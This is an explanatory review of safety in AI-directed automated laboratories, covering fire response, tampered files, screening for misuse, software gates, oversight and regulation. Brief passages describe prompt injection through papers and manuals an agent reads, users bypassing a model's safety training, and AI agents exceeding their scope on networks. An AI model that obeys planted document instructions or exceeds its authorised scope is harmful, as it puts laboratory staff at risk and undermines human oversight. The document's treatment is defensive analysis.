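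The University of Delaware's *Laboratory Incident* describes a student who had just opened the hood to adjust a thermometer when a vessel exploded. The student's face was burned, but the student put out the fire with an extinguisher while a friend called for help. With someone there, the fire was smaller, but a person was hurt. Taking people out of the room prevents some injuries but allows larger fires, so it is probably worthwhile only if something else can put the fire out.

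Mobile robots may also make a fire worse. Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Chemist Eye*, warn that the robots could keep working during a fire until someone shuts them down by hand, and that their lithium batteries are flammable. Sending them to a fixed parking place is not always safe, because the route may go through the fire. Their system uses ordinary and infrared cameras to look for hot spots, people without laboratory coats and people lying on the floor, and a language model that can read images suggests where to move the robots.

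The preprint reported that the system was right about hazards 97% of the time. The peer-reviewed version, *Chemist Eye* (2026), reports 88% for hazards and 95% for the system's decisions about what to do. At 88%, such a system is useful alongside a smoke detector but is a poor replacement for one. The tests used recordings from a real laboratory and don't show how the robots would behave in smoke.

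The older remedy is to design experiments that fail safely. Lab Manager describes a Dow Chemical policy that unattended experiments should shut themselves down when something fails. A spring-loaded valve that closes when the power goes off works even if the agent has not identified the failure.

### Altered files, misleading text and stolen accounts

Someone could also cause these failures on purpose. *Safe-SDL* warns that attackers could use the network between an AI planner and a remote laboratory to gain unauthorised access or insert commands. It doesn't report an intrusion, so the points below are a hazard analysis.

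Altering an instrument's files can change its results even though the instrument still works normally. In the dye example from the start, software divides the absorbance by a stored constant of 20,000 to get a concentration. If someone changes the constant to 16,000, every yield comes out 25% too high, so the true 62% becomes 77.5%, but the readings look as consistent as before. A reference sample of known concentration would reveal the change because its result would also be 25% too high. Changing the list of which sample is in which well would be harder to detect, since the readings would all be correct.

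Files that contain safety limits are a more serious target. Some of the new device descriptions take limits from notes that users type, so anyone who can edit those notes may be able to loosen the limits. Laboratories can keep signed copies of the files and compare them with the ones in use before each run. A signature shows that nobody has altered the file since someone approved it.

Agents also read papers, manuals and supplier documents, and an attacker could place instructions in them, which security researchers call prompt injection. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the documents as text, and may treat text in a document as an instruction. A false statement in a document, such as the wrong storage temperature for a chemical, could also do harm. Two defences are to limit which documents can influence a command, and to check the final command with software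 that never reads the documents.

An intruder with stolen credentials can send commands as a trusted user. Schema validation doesn't help much because it checks the form of an experiment, not who sent it. *Safe-SDL* reports that Emerald Cloud Lab uses authentication and encrypted connections, and checks each command against the authorised experiment. This last check still works after a password leaks, as long as the thief cannot also authorise new experiments.

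AI agents exceeded their scope on computer networks in 2026. This is only indirect evidence about the risks of connecting models to laboratory instruments, because those agents were not operating laboratory equipment, which can have physical safeguards that no command can override.

### Misuse of remote laboratories

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) lists biosecurity separately from hardware safety because a harmful experiment can run without a spill, a collision or a stolen password.

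Practical skill has long been one of the barriers to misuse. People learn much of this skill, such as how to handle cells without contaminating them, by repetition, and a novice with a correct written procedure often fails. In a cloud laboratory, machines and trained staff do the handling. If an agent also writes the instructions and works out why a run failed, the customer needs even less experience. Coscientist's builders warned in 2023 that untrained people could in principle use such a system to make dangerous substances, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI betreibt selbständig Chemielabor*.

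A commercial cloud laboratory may also be a poor place to do harm, because it offers a limited range of methods and materials, its staff load the machines, and it keeps detailed records that investigators could use. Cloud laboratories say they review scheduled experiments and can reject any that look illegal or dangerous. These arguments apply less to a private automated laboratory without outside customers to check or outside staff who could object to an experiment.

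Screening has two parts. Customer screening checks whether the person and institution placing the order exist, have a plausible reason for the work, and hold any necessary licences. Order screening checks what the experiment would use or make. Software compares the materials, organisms or DNA sequences with lists of dangerous ones, and a specialist reviews the matches. Someone using a stolen account from a respected university could pass customer screening, so order screening has to work without relying on the customer's reputation.

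Some agents have built-in screening. ChemCrow, a language-model system for chemistry, checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals and weapons precursors before it plans a synthesis. *Safe-SDL* recommends a second check outside the model, against a list of permitted materials, in case a user has bypassed the model's safety training.

Closed loops make order screening harder because the customer's order isn't the full list of experiments. A provider may approve a campaign on Monday, and by Wednesday the agent may have chosen hundreds of combinations that nobody has reviewed. Providers could screen each new experiment as the agent proposes it, or control which materials the lab stocks. GPT-5 could suggest new reagents at Ginkgo, for example, but people had to buy them, which gave them a chance to refuse. Neither check is perfect, since the risk may lie in how an agent combines materials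 that are harmless separately.

### A trial with human hands

The best experimental evidence on AI and practical skill comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 153 novices worked on biology laboratory tasks with either language models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. The trial found no sign that the models helped novices finish the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with models completed, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

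But the percentages correspond to only about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the data can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the completion rate. Newer models may also give better advice.

The trial also doesn't test what would happen in an automated laboratory, because the participants did the work by hand. A novice with perfect advice from a model could still spill a sample or contaminate a culture. A robot would prevent some of these failures but introduce others, such as a protocol the machine can't run or an order the provider refuses.

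A trial of laboratory automation could give novices the same harmless task and randomly assign them to a bench or a remote laboratory, each with or without an AI agent. If the agent helped only in the remote laboratory, that would suggest that a lack of practical skill had been the main obstacle in the original trial. Researchers could also send the novices' orders through the provider's normal screening to see how many a reviewer questioned.

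## Tests of software limits on what an agent may do

A laboratory can let an agent choose experiments without giving it direct control of the instruments. The agent proposes an action, and separate software either blocks it or sends it to the instrument. Because this software follows fixed rules, engineers can test it before the agent starts work.

*PUDA* (2026) describes a simple software limit. The agent picks a named command and fills in its settings, but people have reviewed the code that moves the hardware, and the agent can't rewrite that code during an experiment. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter limit for experiments at Duke University on trapped ions (charged atoms held in place by electric fields). The agent writes its own control code, but each request needs its own digital permit to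 reach the hardware. Software issues the permit after testing the code in a simulation, or a person issues it for sensitive actions. The team designed the system to guard against an agent's mistakes rather than malice, but also tried to get around the checks to find out what to strengthen.

### Eight layers of protection

Schema validation rejects a request with no temperature or a negative volume. Ginkgo's staff added a rule of this kind after GPT-5 overfilled some wells. But a request can pass schema validation and still make no sense at that point in the experiment, so *LabEvolver* (2026) adds checks on the order of steps and on whether an action is physically possible. For example, it stops a robot arm from picking up a pH meter while the arm is holding a test tube.

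Simulation on a digital twin catches errors that depend on the state of the equipment, such as drawing liquid from an empty well, but misses anything the twin leaves out. Duke's simulator runs the agent's script and compares every voltage, frequency and pulse with limits for each device. Its simulated light detector always counts zero photons, so if a script does one thing in the dark and another when it detects light, the simulator tests only the first. The system tries to reject such scripts, but can't recognise all of them.

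Campaign limits stop an agent from using up a week's samples in one night or measuring samples outside the plan, but not from running a bad experiment within those limits. An approved-method list restricts the agent to instrument settings that staff have already tested. A method that worked on earlier samples can still fail on a new one, for example if the sample clogs the instrument.

A device claim reserves an instrument for one program at a time, but that program can still send a harmful command.

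Interlocks act on the machine itself. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of rupture disks, which burst to release pressure from a vessel even if all the control software has failed. Each interlock protects against one kind of danger, so a rupture disk offers no protection from a toxic product. As a safeguard, the Duke team gave the agent no connection to one hazardous device, an oven that supplies atoms to the trap.

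An emergency stop works only if someone notices the problem and stopping is safe. Switching off the stirrer and the cooling during a hot reaction, for example, could make things worse.

The action log lets people reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't prevent any action. Duke's log is append-only, so software can add entries but not change old ones. *Safe-SDL* recommends cryptographic signatures, which reveal later changes. Neither method shows that an entry was correct when the software wrote it.

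*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a task can end unsafely even if the gate blocks every unsafe action. Suppose a reaction needs a neutralising solution after ten minutes, but the gate blocks this step because another job has reserved the pipette. The block follows the rules, but the reaction continues. The software also needs a safe way to finish or abandon an experiment.

### Twenty-eight wells in Toronto

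*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes a test of several of these layers in a real campaign at the University of Toronto. The campaign studied a reaction that joins two molecules of p-toluidine to make an azo compound, a type of molecule used in dyes. The agent proposed testing six oxidants at four doses each, plus four controls, or 28 wells in total. Chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared the plate by hand.

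The researcher first approved the objective, wells, method, injection volume and maximum number of injections, and separately switched on "agent execution". The agent then chose which well to measure next by LC-MS, a technique that separates a mixture and measures the masses of its components.

The agent's server first compared every request with the campaign limits. A database service then confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the researcher's project. Next, a service on the instrument's computer claimed the instrument and checked the method list and the queue. Finally, the software checked whether the run had started.

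The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not switched on agent execution | 1 | Agent's server |
| The experiment already had a campaign | 2 | Agent's server |
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 | Agent's server |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent's server |
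| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument's computer |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Instrument's computer |

The agent adapted to the refusals. When execution was off, for example, it posted its request in the shared workspace for the researcher to review.

These refusals prevented wasted injections and confusion over the instrument, but none involved an obvious danger. The agent never asked for an unapproved method or exceeded its budget. The campaign therefore shows that the routine checks work on a real instrument, but gives little evidence of how the more important limits would hold up if an agent tried to break them.

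The agent's longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. All 12 refusals happened in the first 52 minutes of the campaign, so at least seven and a half hours of this period passed without one. The period is encouraging evidence of the agent's ability to work alone, but it hardly tested the checks.

Twenty-six of the plate's 28 wells produced usable data. The agent flagged the other two as probable failed transfers, and it excluded a third well from one analysis because the instrument had drawn a poor sample. Potassium permanganate was the best oxidant, and its highest dose gave the strongest signal. The best wells of the next three oxidants produced only about 7–8% as much signal and were too close to rank.

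Three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the product and agreed with it. The team also made a pure sample of the compound, and it matched the product. When they repeated the analysis in the instrument maker's software, the same well ranked first.

These are good checks on how the agent read the plate, but they can't reveal a mistake in preparing it. The signal fell from 78% of the best well's to 27% when the permanganate dose rose from one equivalent to two, then rose to 100% at four equivalents. With one well per condition, nobody can tell whether the dip came from the chemistry or from a badly prepared well.

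### The same plate with a smaller budget

The researcher asked the agent to measure every well, so the physical campaign couldn't test how effectively the agent chooses wells when injections are scarce. The team therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns with the same agent and checks, and with budgets from 1 to 28 injections. In these campaigns, a simulated instrument returned the stored measurement for each well the agent picked.

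The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It found the best well in two of the three campaigns with a budget of four injections and in every campaign with a budget of eight or more.

The team acknowledges that random order is easy to beat. For example, a fixed rule that measured the highest dose of each oxidant, row by row, would have reached the best well at the fifth injection, or the sixth if it repeated a failed well. Choosing that rule takes hindsight, but following it requires no language model. The team left comparisons with fixed schedules and Bayesian optimisation for future work.

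In the only campaign with a budget of 28, the agent worked through the plate in order and didn't reach the best well until its 21st injection, despite instructions to minimise injections. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests a limit can change how an agent searches as well as when it has to stop.

### A limit changed outside the approval process

About 20 minutes after approving the physical campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 so that the agent could measure every well. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record without a new approval. The checks then enforced the new limit.

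The change did no harm. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so it would have stayed within the original limit anyway. (The agent had also submitted 11 single injections before the campaign's approval, which didn't count towards either limit.)

But the change exposed the design's most important weakness. The limit was a number in a record, and the checks enforced whatever number the record contained. Checks that refused the 31st injection every time would allow it if someone changed the limit from 30 to 300. A person who approves 20 injections therefore has no guarantee that the software will keep enforcing that limit. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* states that the agent can't change its own limits, but it doesn't describe a test in which the agent tried.

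The Duke system has a similar problem with old approvals. Once a script passes the simulation, the software stores the approval and lets an identical script run later without another simulation. If an operator then lowers a device's maximum voltage, the old approval remains valid until the operator cancels it by hand. During the initial deployment, a separate route to the hardware also bypassed the checks.

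To prevent outdated approvals, the software could tie each approval to the exact limits in force when it was given and ask for a new one if those limits changed. Approving again would have taken the Toronto researcher a moment. At Duke, a new approval could require simulating every stored script again after each change, which Wang and colleagues consider too burdensome during routine tuning. As a compromise, the software could repeat a script's simulation only when the agent next submits that script.

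The Toronto interface also needs a proper way to amend a campaign, because people will bypass the official process if it doesn't allow ordinary changes of plan.

### Stops that nobody tested

During the Toronto campaign, nobody used the emergency stop or the button that cancels the agent's current turn. The team says it has not tested a campaign where a predefined, undesirable condition pauses the work and calls a person to decide whether to continue.

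This is a serious gap, because under this design a person no longer approves every measurement and steps in only for exceptional cases. That works only if the system detects an exceptional case and calls someone. The 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message don't show that it would have called the researcher if something had gone wrong.

The emergency stop blocks new submissions but lets the current injection finish. That is reasonable for a seven-minute measurement of a fifth of a microlitre. If the same software controlled an overnight heated reaction, it would need a stop that also made the reaction safe.

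*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a system in which the robot waits for someone to intervene if the same fault happens twice in a row. The software identifies a fault by its type and the device or setting it came from, and ignores details such as the time, which would make every fault look new. It also saves the count, so restarting the server doesn't reset it. A campaign can't start until a technician has completed the setup.

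The rule about repeated faults would miss two faults that alternate, so a laboratory should also limit the total number of recoveries.

### Valid commands and safe ones

The Toronto team describes its checks as "operational rather than chemical". The checks would allow a hazardous experiment if it used an approved method on an approved well. *Safe-SDL* calls this kind of problem the "syntax-to-safety gap", where a command can be valid as code but dangerous when a machine carries it out.

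Its first remedy is an operating domain, the stated range of conditions within which an automated system may act. Engineers developed this idea for self-driving cars. In a laboratory, x stands for the current state of the equipment and materials, including temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks. Each rule is a function cᵢ(x) that is zero or negative when the state satisfies the rule. The domain C contains the states that satisfy every rule:

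C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

A limit of 80 °C, for example, becomes c(x) = T − 80, where T is the temperature. A reactor at 79 °C that is warming by 5 °C a minute is within this limit but will reach it in 12 seconds, so the software must also control how the state changes.

*Safe-SDL* proposes control barrier functions for this. A function h(x) is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The laboratory changes according to

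dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f(x) is what happens without intervention, u is the command and g(x) describes the command's effect. The software accepts a command only if

∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is a function that increases with h and is zero at the edge, often just a constant γ times h. The state can therefore move quickly towards the edge when it is far away, but must slow down as it gets closer. If the agent's command u_AI breaks this rule, the software replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't:

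u\* = the permitted u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖²

Suppose a reactor has a limit of 80 °C, so h = 80 − T, and γ is 0.1 per minute. The total warming rate can then be at most 0.1 × (80 − T). At 60 °C the reactor may warm by 2 °C a minute, at 75 °C by 0.5, and at 80 °C not at all. If the agent asks the heater for 5 °C a minute at 60 °C, the software reduces this to 2. If the reaction is also warming the mixture by 1.5 °C a minute, the heater may add only 0.5.

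The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the model leaves out the reaction's own heat, the software will let the heater add its full 2 °C a minute, and the mixture will warm by 3.5 °C a minute. If the reaction alone warms the mixture by 3 °C a minute, switching off the heater isn't enough, and the reactor needs active cooling.

*Safe-SDL* also proposes a sequence for individual operations, which it calls CRUTD.

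1. Create: the agent requests a change, and the software logs the request and the reasoning behind it.
2. Read: the software reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings.
3. Undergo: a digital twin simulates the whole change, including the conditions along the way.
4. Test: the software compares the simulation with the operating domain and the safe region.
5. Do: the hardware carries out the operation, and the software aborts it if the readings depart too far from the prediction.

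The software then confirms that the final state matches the request. The sequence is adapted from databases, which can undo a half-finished transaction. But a robot can't take acid back out of a mixture, so after some failures it can only bring the equipment to a safe state.

*Safe-SDL* presents no measurements from a physical test of the combined framework. The mathematical proofs behind control barrier functions apply only when the model matches the equipment. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026), published months later, includes Safe-SDL as a proposed safety gate and still lists systematic hardware and safety validation as unfinished work.

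The framework would also give a system more autonomy after it completes enough operations, typically hundreds, without an incident. But after 300 operations without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit). That rate may be acceptable for spoiled samples, but not for fires.

### VERID's physical tests

Google's VERID applies part of this framework on a real liquid-handling robot. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes how VERID stores container capacities, clearances, shaking speeds and incompatible chemicals as rules in a digital twin. Before the robot acts, the software runs the agent's commands on a copy of the twin's current state and rejects them if they break a rule. It repeats the check against the live state just before execution. This resembles the Undergo and Test steps of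 CRUTD, but the tests don't include a barrier function that corrects commands during a run.

In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected the command because the tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, a difference a person could easily have missed.

The agent mixed the liquid with seven tips instead, which caused a problem the simulation didn't detect. Mixing coated the insides of those seven tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the test wells. The eighth tip had stayed dry, so its readings looked too low even though they were correct. The agent worked this out by changing which tip stayed dry and seeing the low reading move with it. The seven coated tips had delivered about 41% too much dye.

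The simulation also didn't show dye settling at the bottom of the wells. Each dilution should have halved the concentration, but for three of the four dyes it fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. The agent suggested poor mixing as a possible cause, and a person found the cause by watching a video of the wells from the side. VERID's twin tracks volumes but doesn't model how liquids mix or stick to plastic.

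VERID's physical tests provide evidence that a digital twin can stop an impossible movement. The tests used only food colouring and water, so they could not show whether the chemical rules prevent dangerous reactions.

### Heating the wrong vessel

Suppose an agent sends the command "heat vessel 7 to 60 °C for 30 minutes". Staff have set the heater's limit at 80 °C, which suits the water-based reactions they usually run. But vessel 7 is open and contains diethyl ether, a solvent that boils at about 35 °C. Heating the vessel would boil the ether and release vapour that a spark could ignite.

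| Layer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Passes | The command is complete, and 60 °C is below the limit |
| Simulation of volumes and movements | Passes | Nothing collides or overflows |
| Campaign limits | Passes | The approved plan includes heating vessel 7 |
| Approved-method list | Passes | Staff have approved heating at 60 °C |
| Device claim | Passes | The heater is free |
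| Check of the vessel's contents | Blocks the command | 60 °C is above the boiling point of ether |
| Cut-out at 90 °C | Does nothing | The heater never gets that hot |
| Vapour sensor connected to the heater | Cuts the power | Vapour has already escaped |
| Emergency stop | May help | Someone has to notice in time |
| Action log | Records the command | It has no power to block |

Only the layer that checks the action and the contents together would stop the command before heating starts. It could be a separate check or part of a more detailed simulation.

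*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns written laboratory rules into checks of this kind. Each check specifies the substances, the actions it covers, the condition to test and the response. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a check that blocks the robot from pouring one into a container that holds the other. The system tracks each container's contents, volume, capacity and temperature, so it could also support a rule against heating an open vessel above its solvent's boiling point.

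In simulated tasks, 23.8% of events were still unsafe with the full system, compared with 34.2% with simple text matching and 39.5% when the same language model translated the rules without special training. The improvement is modest, and much of the difficulty is in translating the rules. For rules from unfamiliar sources, the system reproduced the exact condition that human annotators had written only 23% of the time. A laboratory would do better to have people write and test the few rules that prevent fires and toxic gas.

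Even a perfect rule depends on an accurate record of what is in the vessel. If a technician refilled vessel 7 with ether and the database still lists water, the check will pass the command. Adding a digital twin that uses the same database wouldn't help, because it would also simulate water. The laboratory needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the record. A balance under the vessel would work in this case, because 10 millilitres of water weigh about 10 grams and 10 millilitres of ether only about 7.

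## What people can oversee once they leave the loop

Software limits still leave work for people. Someone has to set the limits, respond when a run stops and decide whether to believe the results. People can oversee a closed loop in four main ways:

- They can approve every experiment before it runs.
- They can approve a campaign in advance and let the agent choose experiments within it.
- They can supervise by exception, which means that the system works alone and calls someone when a reading or request falls outside set bounds.
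- They can audit afterwards, by checking records, data and samples.

An audit can stop a false result from spreading, but it comes too late to prevent a fire.

### How many hours review takes

Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures in the six steps of the Ginkgo campaign. At one minute each, approving them all would have taken about 492 hours. The other rows in this table use made-up review times for comparison.

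| Form of oversight | What a person would review | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every mixture | 29,527 mixtures, 1 minute each | 492 hours |
| Approving every plate | 480 plates, 10 minutes each | 80 hours |
| Approving each step as a campaign | 6 plans, 2 hours each | 12 hours |
| Supervising by exception | 1% of mixtures, 5 minutes each | 25 hours |
| Auditing afterwards | 300 random mixtures, 10 minutes each | 50 hours |

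One full-time reviewer could have done 492 hours of review within the project's six months. But a minute is only long enough to notice an error like a negative volume, which software can detect faster. The robots would also have had to wait whenever the reviewer was asleep.

Reviewing whole plates is quicker, but it might not have caught GPT-5's unit-conversion error. The mistake was in the code, so the recipes on the affected plate may have looked sensible.

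If 1% of mixtures are bad, an audit of 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of including at least one bad mixture. The two flawed plates held only about 0.4% of the mixtures, so the same audit would have had roughly a 70% chance of including a mixture from either plate.

In small campaigns, the problem is instead the wait between requests. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes a campaign of 20 injections. A chemist could have reviewed them all in less than half an hour, but the agent spread its requests over many hours, so approving each one would have meant staying available the whole time.

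Review is also scarce outside individual laboratories. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) argues that most research has gone into improving the agents, not into helping scientists inspect the large volumes of work the agents produce.

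### Trusting the machine too much

Few studies measure how well people supervise AI-directed laboratories, partly because few people do it yet. Cenevo, a laboratory software company, surveyed more than 110 life-science professionals and found that only 5% used AI agents in production (Cenevo, 2026). Most of the evidence therefore has to come from other kinds of work.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

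The closest laboratory evidence comes from pathology. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of the 560 aided judgements, an expert who had been right the first time switched to a wrong answer after bad advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

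Some of those reversals might have happened anyway, because people don't always give the same estimate twice and nobody repeated the task without the AI. The experts could also see the original image, while a scientist who reviews a finished plate may have only the numbers.

Evidence from programming suggests that approving one action at a time works badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected commands from a coding agent. Partway through, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. If the 5% rate held in a laboratory, a person approving experiments one by one would catch about one in 20 dangerous ones.

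In ordinary use, people rejected 3% of the agent's individual requests but 39% of its plans. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic alternative to manual approval, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a chemist would. Users may also reject a plan out of preference rather than because they found a danger. But the gap suggests that people read plans more carefully than repeated requests, which is a reason to have them approve whole campaigns rather than individual steps.

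Laboratories already depend on users to confirm that liquid-handling robots are set up correctly, according to *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026). The paper lists errors such as plates in the wrong slot and the wrong rack of tips, and proposes a camera that checks the set-up independently.

### Taking over after a quiet night

Supervision by exception works only if someone can take over in time. *Design of a Robot-Assisted Chemical Dialysis System* (2026) summarises earlier research in which high levels of automation left people less aware of what was happening and slower to intervene when a system failed. Moderate automation may keep scientists more engaged. These findings come from research on automation in general.

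*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* tested part of the problem in a laboratory by having people steer a robot arm remotely with a camera and a 3D mouse. In one experiment, eight participants had to move the arm around obstacles and line up its camera with a marker. Fewer than half succeeded in the first two attempts, mostly because they overextended the arm or put its joints in a position that restricted its movement. All eight succeeded on the sixth attempt.

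In another experiment, six people dealt with an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. When a single knob controlled every movement, they completed the interrupted transfer 71% of the time. Moving two of the tilting controls to separate buttons raised this to 86%.

The results suggest that a little practice helps a lot, though eight people are too few to establish a success rate. The participants were also already at the controls and knew what they had to fix, so the study doesn't measure how long people need to take over after hours of inactivity, when they might first have to wake up, log in and work out what has gone wrong.

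A 15-minute delay in a person's response may not matter if a vial holder is missing, but a runaway reaction could be over before anyone responds, so interlocks have to handle faults like that.

People may also lose the skills they need to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which drew on industrial process control, explains that automation leaves people to handle rare, serious failures but takes away the routine work that maintained their skills. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, apply this idea to self-driving laboratories. They think young scientists may never learn, for example, how a pipette feels when something is wrong. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of lost skill.

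Hospital laboratories have more experience with automation. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* describes a hospital where automation let the same number of staff handle more tests and shifted their work towards oversight and troubleshooting. *Automation and artificial intelligence in the clinical microbiology laboratory* warns that when an automated line fails, working by hand may be slower or impossible. A research laboratory could have its staff process a few samples by hand each month to keep their skills in use and provide an independent check on the machines.

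### Too many alarms

Alarm fatigue sets in when people receive so many false or unimportant alarms that they stop responding. The muted fume hood alarms in UC Riverside's poll suggest that laboratories already have this problem. The better figures on alarm fatigue come from hospitals.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians overrode a median of 87% of warnings about drug interactions. One medical centre's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classified 92% of them as insignificant. The centre then redesigned the system and cut alerts by 75%. If the new system kept every significant alert, the proportion of alerts that were significant rose from 8% to about a third.

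*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. In some cases staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

If a closed-loop laboratory runs 500 experiments a day and applies ten checks to each, a false alarm rate of 1% per check produces 50 false alarms a day. Reducing this to one a day would require a rate of 0.02%. Few checks have a rate that low, so only urgent problems should wake someone, and the rest can wait for a morning review.

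### What scientists are willing to hand over

*Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung, Yager and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2023 survey of 102 materials researchers. Of the 54 experimentalists who answered a question about tasks they would not automate, 26% were comfortable automating their whole workflow. The others wanted people to keep certain tasks, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting data.

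Respondents who considered themselves experts in automation had no concerns about trusting it, while others wanted a way to check the results without using it. The experts may have learned from experience that automation is reliable, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to become experts.

Respondents also preferred not to automate tasks that seemed unsafe, which surprised Hung and colleagues. One reason was that people and robots usually share a workspace, and a robot may not recognise a hazard. Hung and colleagues add that many students may find watching robots at least as dull as bench work. That is a problem for any safety plan that relies on students staying alert.

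The survey recruited people by email and social media, so it may not represent the field, and it took place before language-model agents were common in laboratories. Douglas (2025) studied how researchers perceive the automation of science and also discusses their emphasis on keeping a human in the loop. Leonel da Silva and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share who worried about AI making things up rose from 51% to 64%.

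### The dispute over keeping people in the loop

Le Cong of Stanford University, who co-founded the laboratory AI project LabOS, argues in the biotechnology magazine GEN that scientists should set the objectives and constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results. AI would carry out the experiments and need approval for any action not in the protocol. His case is strong because the scientists' decisions depend on things a loop may not measure, such as whether a result is useful or what else could explain it, as with Adam's glutaminase gene.

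Human interpretation can still be wrong, as the MatterGen dispute showed. In a closed loop, people also interpret data that the agent chose to collect, so they may never see the results that would have changed their minds. Cong suggests adding his approval rule to the agent's instructions, but an instruction can fail unless separate software enforces it.

In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026) recommend hybrid control for bioprocessing, which uses living cells to make products such as medicines. A laboratory would fully automate a few core processes and connect them to others that people carry out partly or wholly by hand. Automating a step that a laboratory rarely uses may cost more than it saves. Processes also behave differently and face stricter safety rules as they grow from a few millilitres to as much as 200,000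 litres. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* also favours supervised autonomy for shared national facilities, where failures are expensive and users' experiments vary widely.

Hybrid control creates more hand-offs between people and machines, and each one is a chance to load the wrong plate. It may also keep people doing work that a machine would do more consistently. Helleckes and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how often new AI tools for designing and running experiments fail and what oversight they need. Their proposal is a sensible starting point, but nobody has shown that it is the best division of work.

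People who favour more autonomy point out that manual work isn't very safe either. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of scientists' hands-on work, eight participants described trouble remembering procedures, and five described lapses of memory or attention during a task. A robot working within approved limits handles the 200th sample the same way as the first, and it can keep people away from toxic materials. In a user study of the robotic chemistry assistant *ORGANA* (2024), participants reported less physical effort and frustration than in manual experiments. Cong also cites evidence that autonomous vehicles crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers.

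Car companies can count miles and crashes, but laboratories don't publish how many experiments they run or most of their accidents. Less frustration doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, and a tired person may still notice a smell or a cracked flask that no sensor detects. Bounded autonomy may well be safer for repetitive work with mild chemicals, but proving it would require counting errors and near misses for the same procedure with and without it.

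*Safe-SDL* warns that as laboratories become faster and more complex, operators understand less of what the system is doing, and their oversight may become a rubber stamp. The testers' approval of dangerous commands supports this concern. A rubber stamp can be worse than no approval if it leads others to assume that someone has checked.

Defenders of sign-off can reply that fewer and better approvals would solve much of the problem. A signature also identifies someone who can answer questions later, even if the signer missed the fault. The high rejection rate for plans partly supports this reply, but it doesn't justify asking a scientist to approve the thirtieth plate of the day, which software could check more reliably.

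### Which rules apply

Most laboratory safety law covers the hazard regardless of who or what chose the experiment. In the United States, OSHA's laboratory standard requires employers to write a chemical hygiene plan for laboratories that use hazardous chemicals. The plan must designate the people responsible for carrying it out and state which operations need the employer's prior approval. A laboratory could add unattended campaigns by AI agents to those operations without any change in the law.

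Employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an inpatient hospitalisation within 24 hours. OSHA's reporting rules don't cover near misses.

Employers in the European Union are responsible for their workers' safety, and the Chemical Agents Directive lets them begin a new activity with hazardous chemicals only after they have assessed the risk and put the necessary protection in place. An AI agent can choose a new combination of chemicals overnight, so the assessment has to cover everything the agent could choose. If it covers only the chemist's original examples, the agent may start an activity that nobody has assessed.

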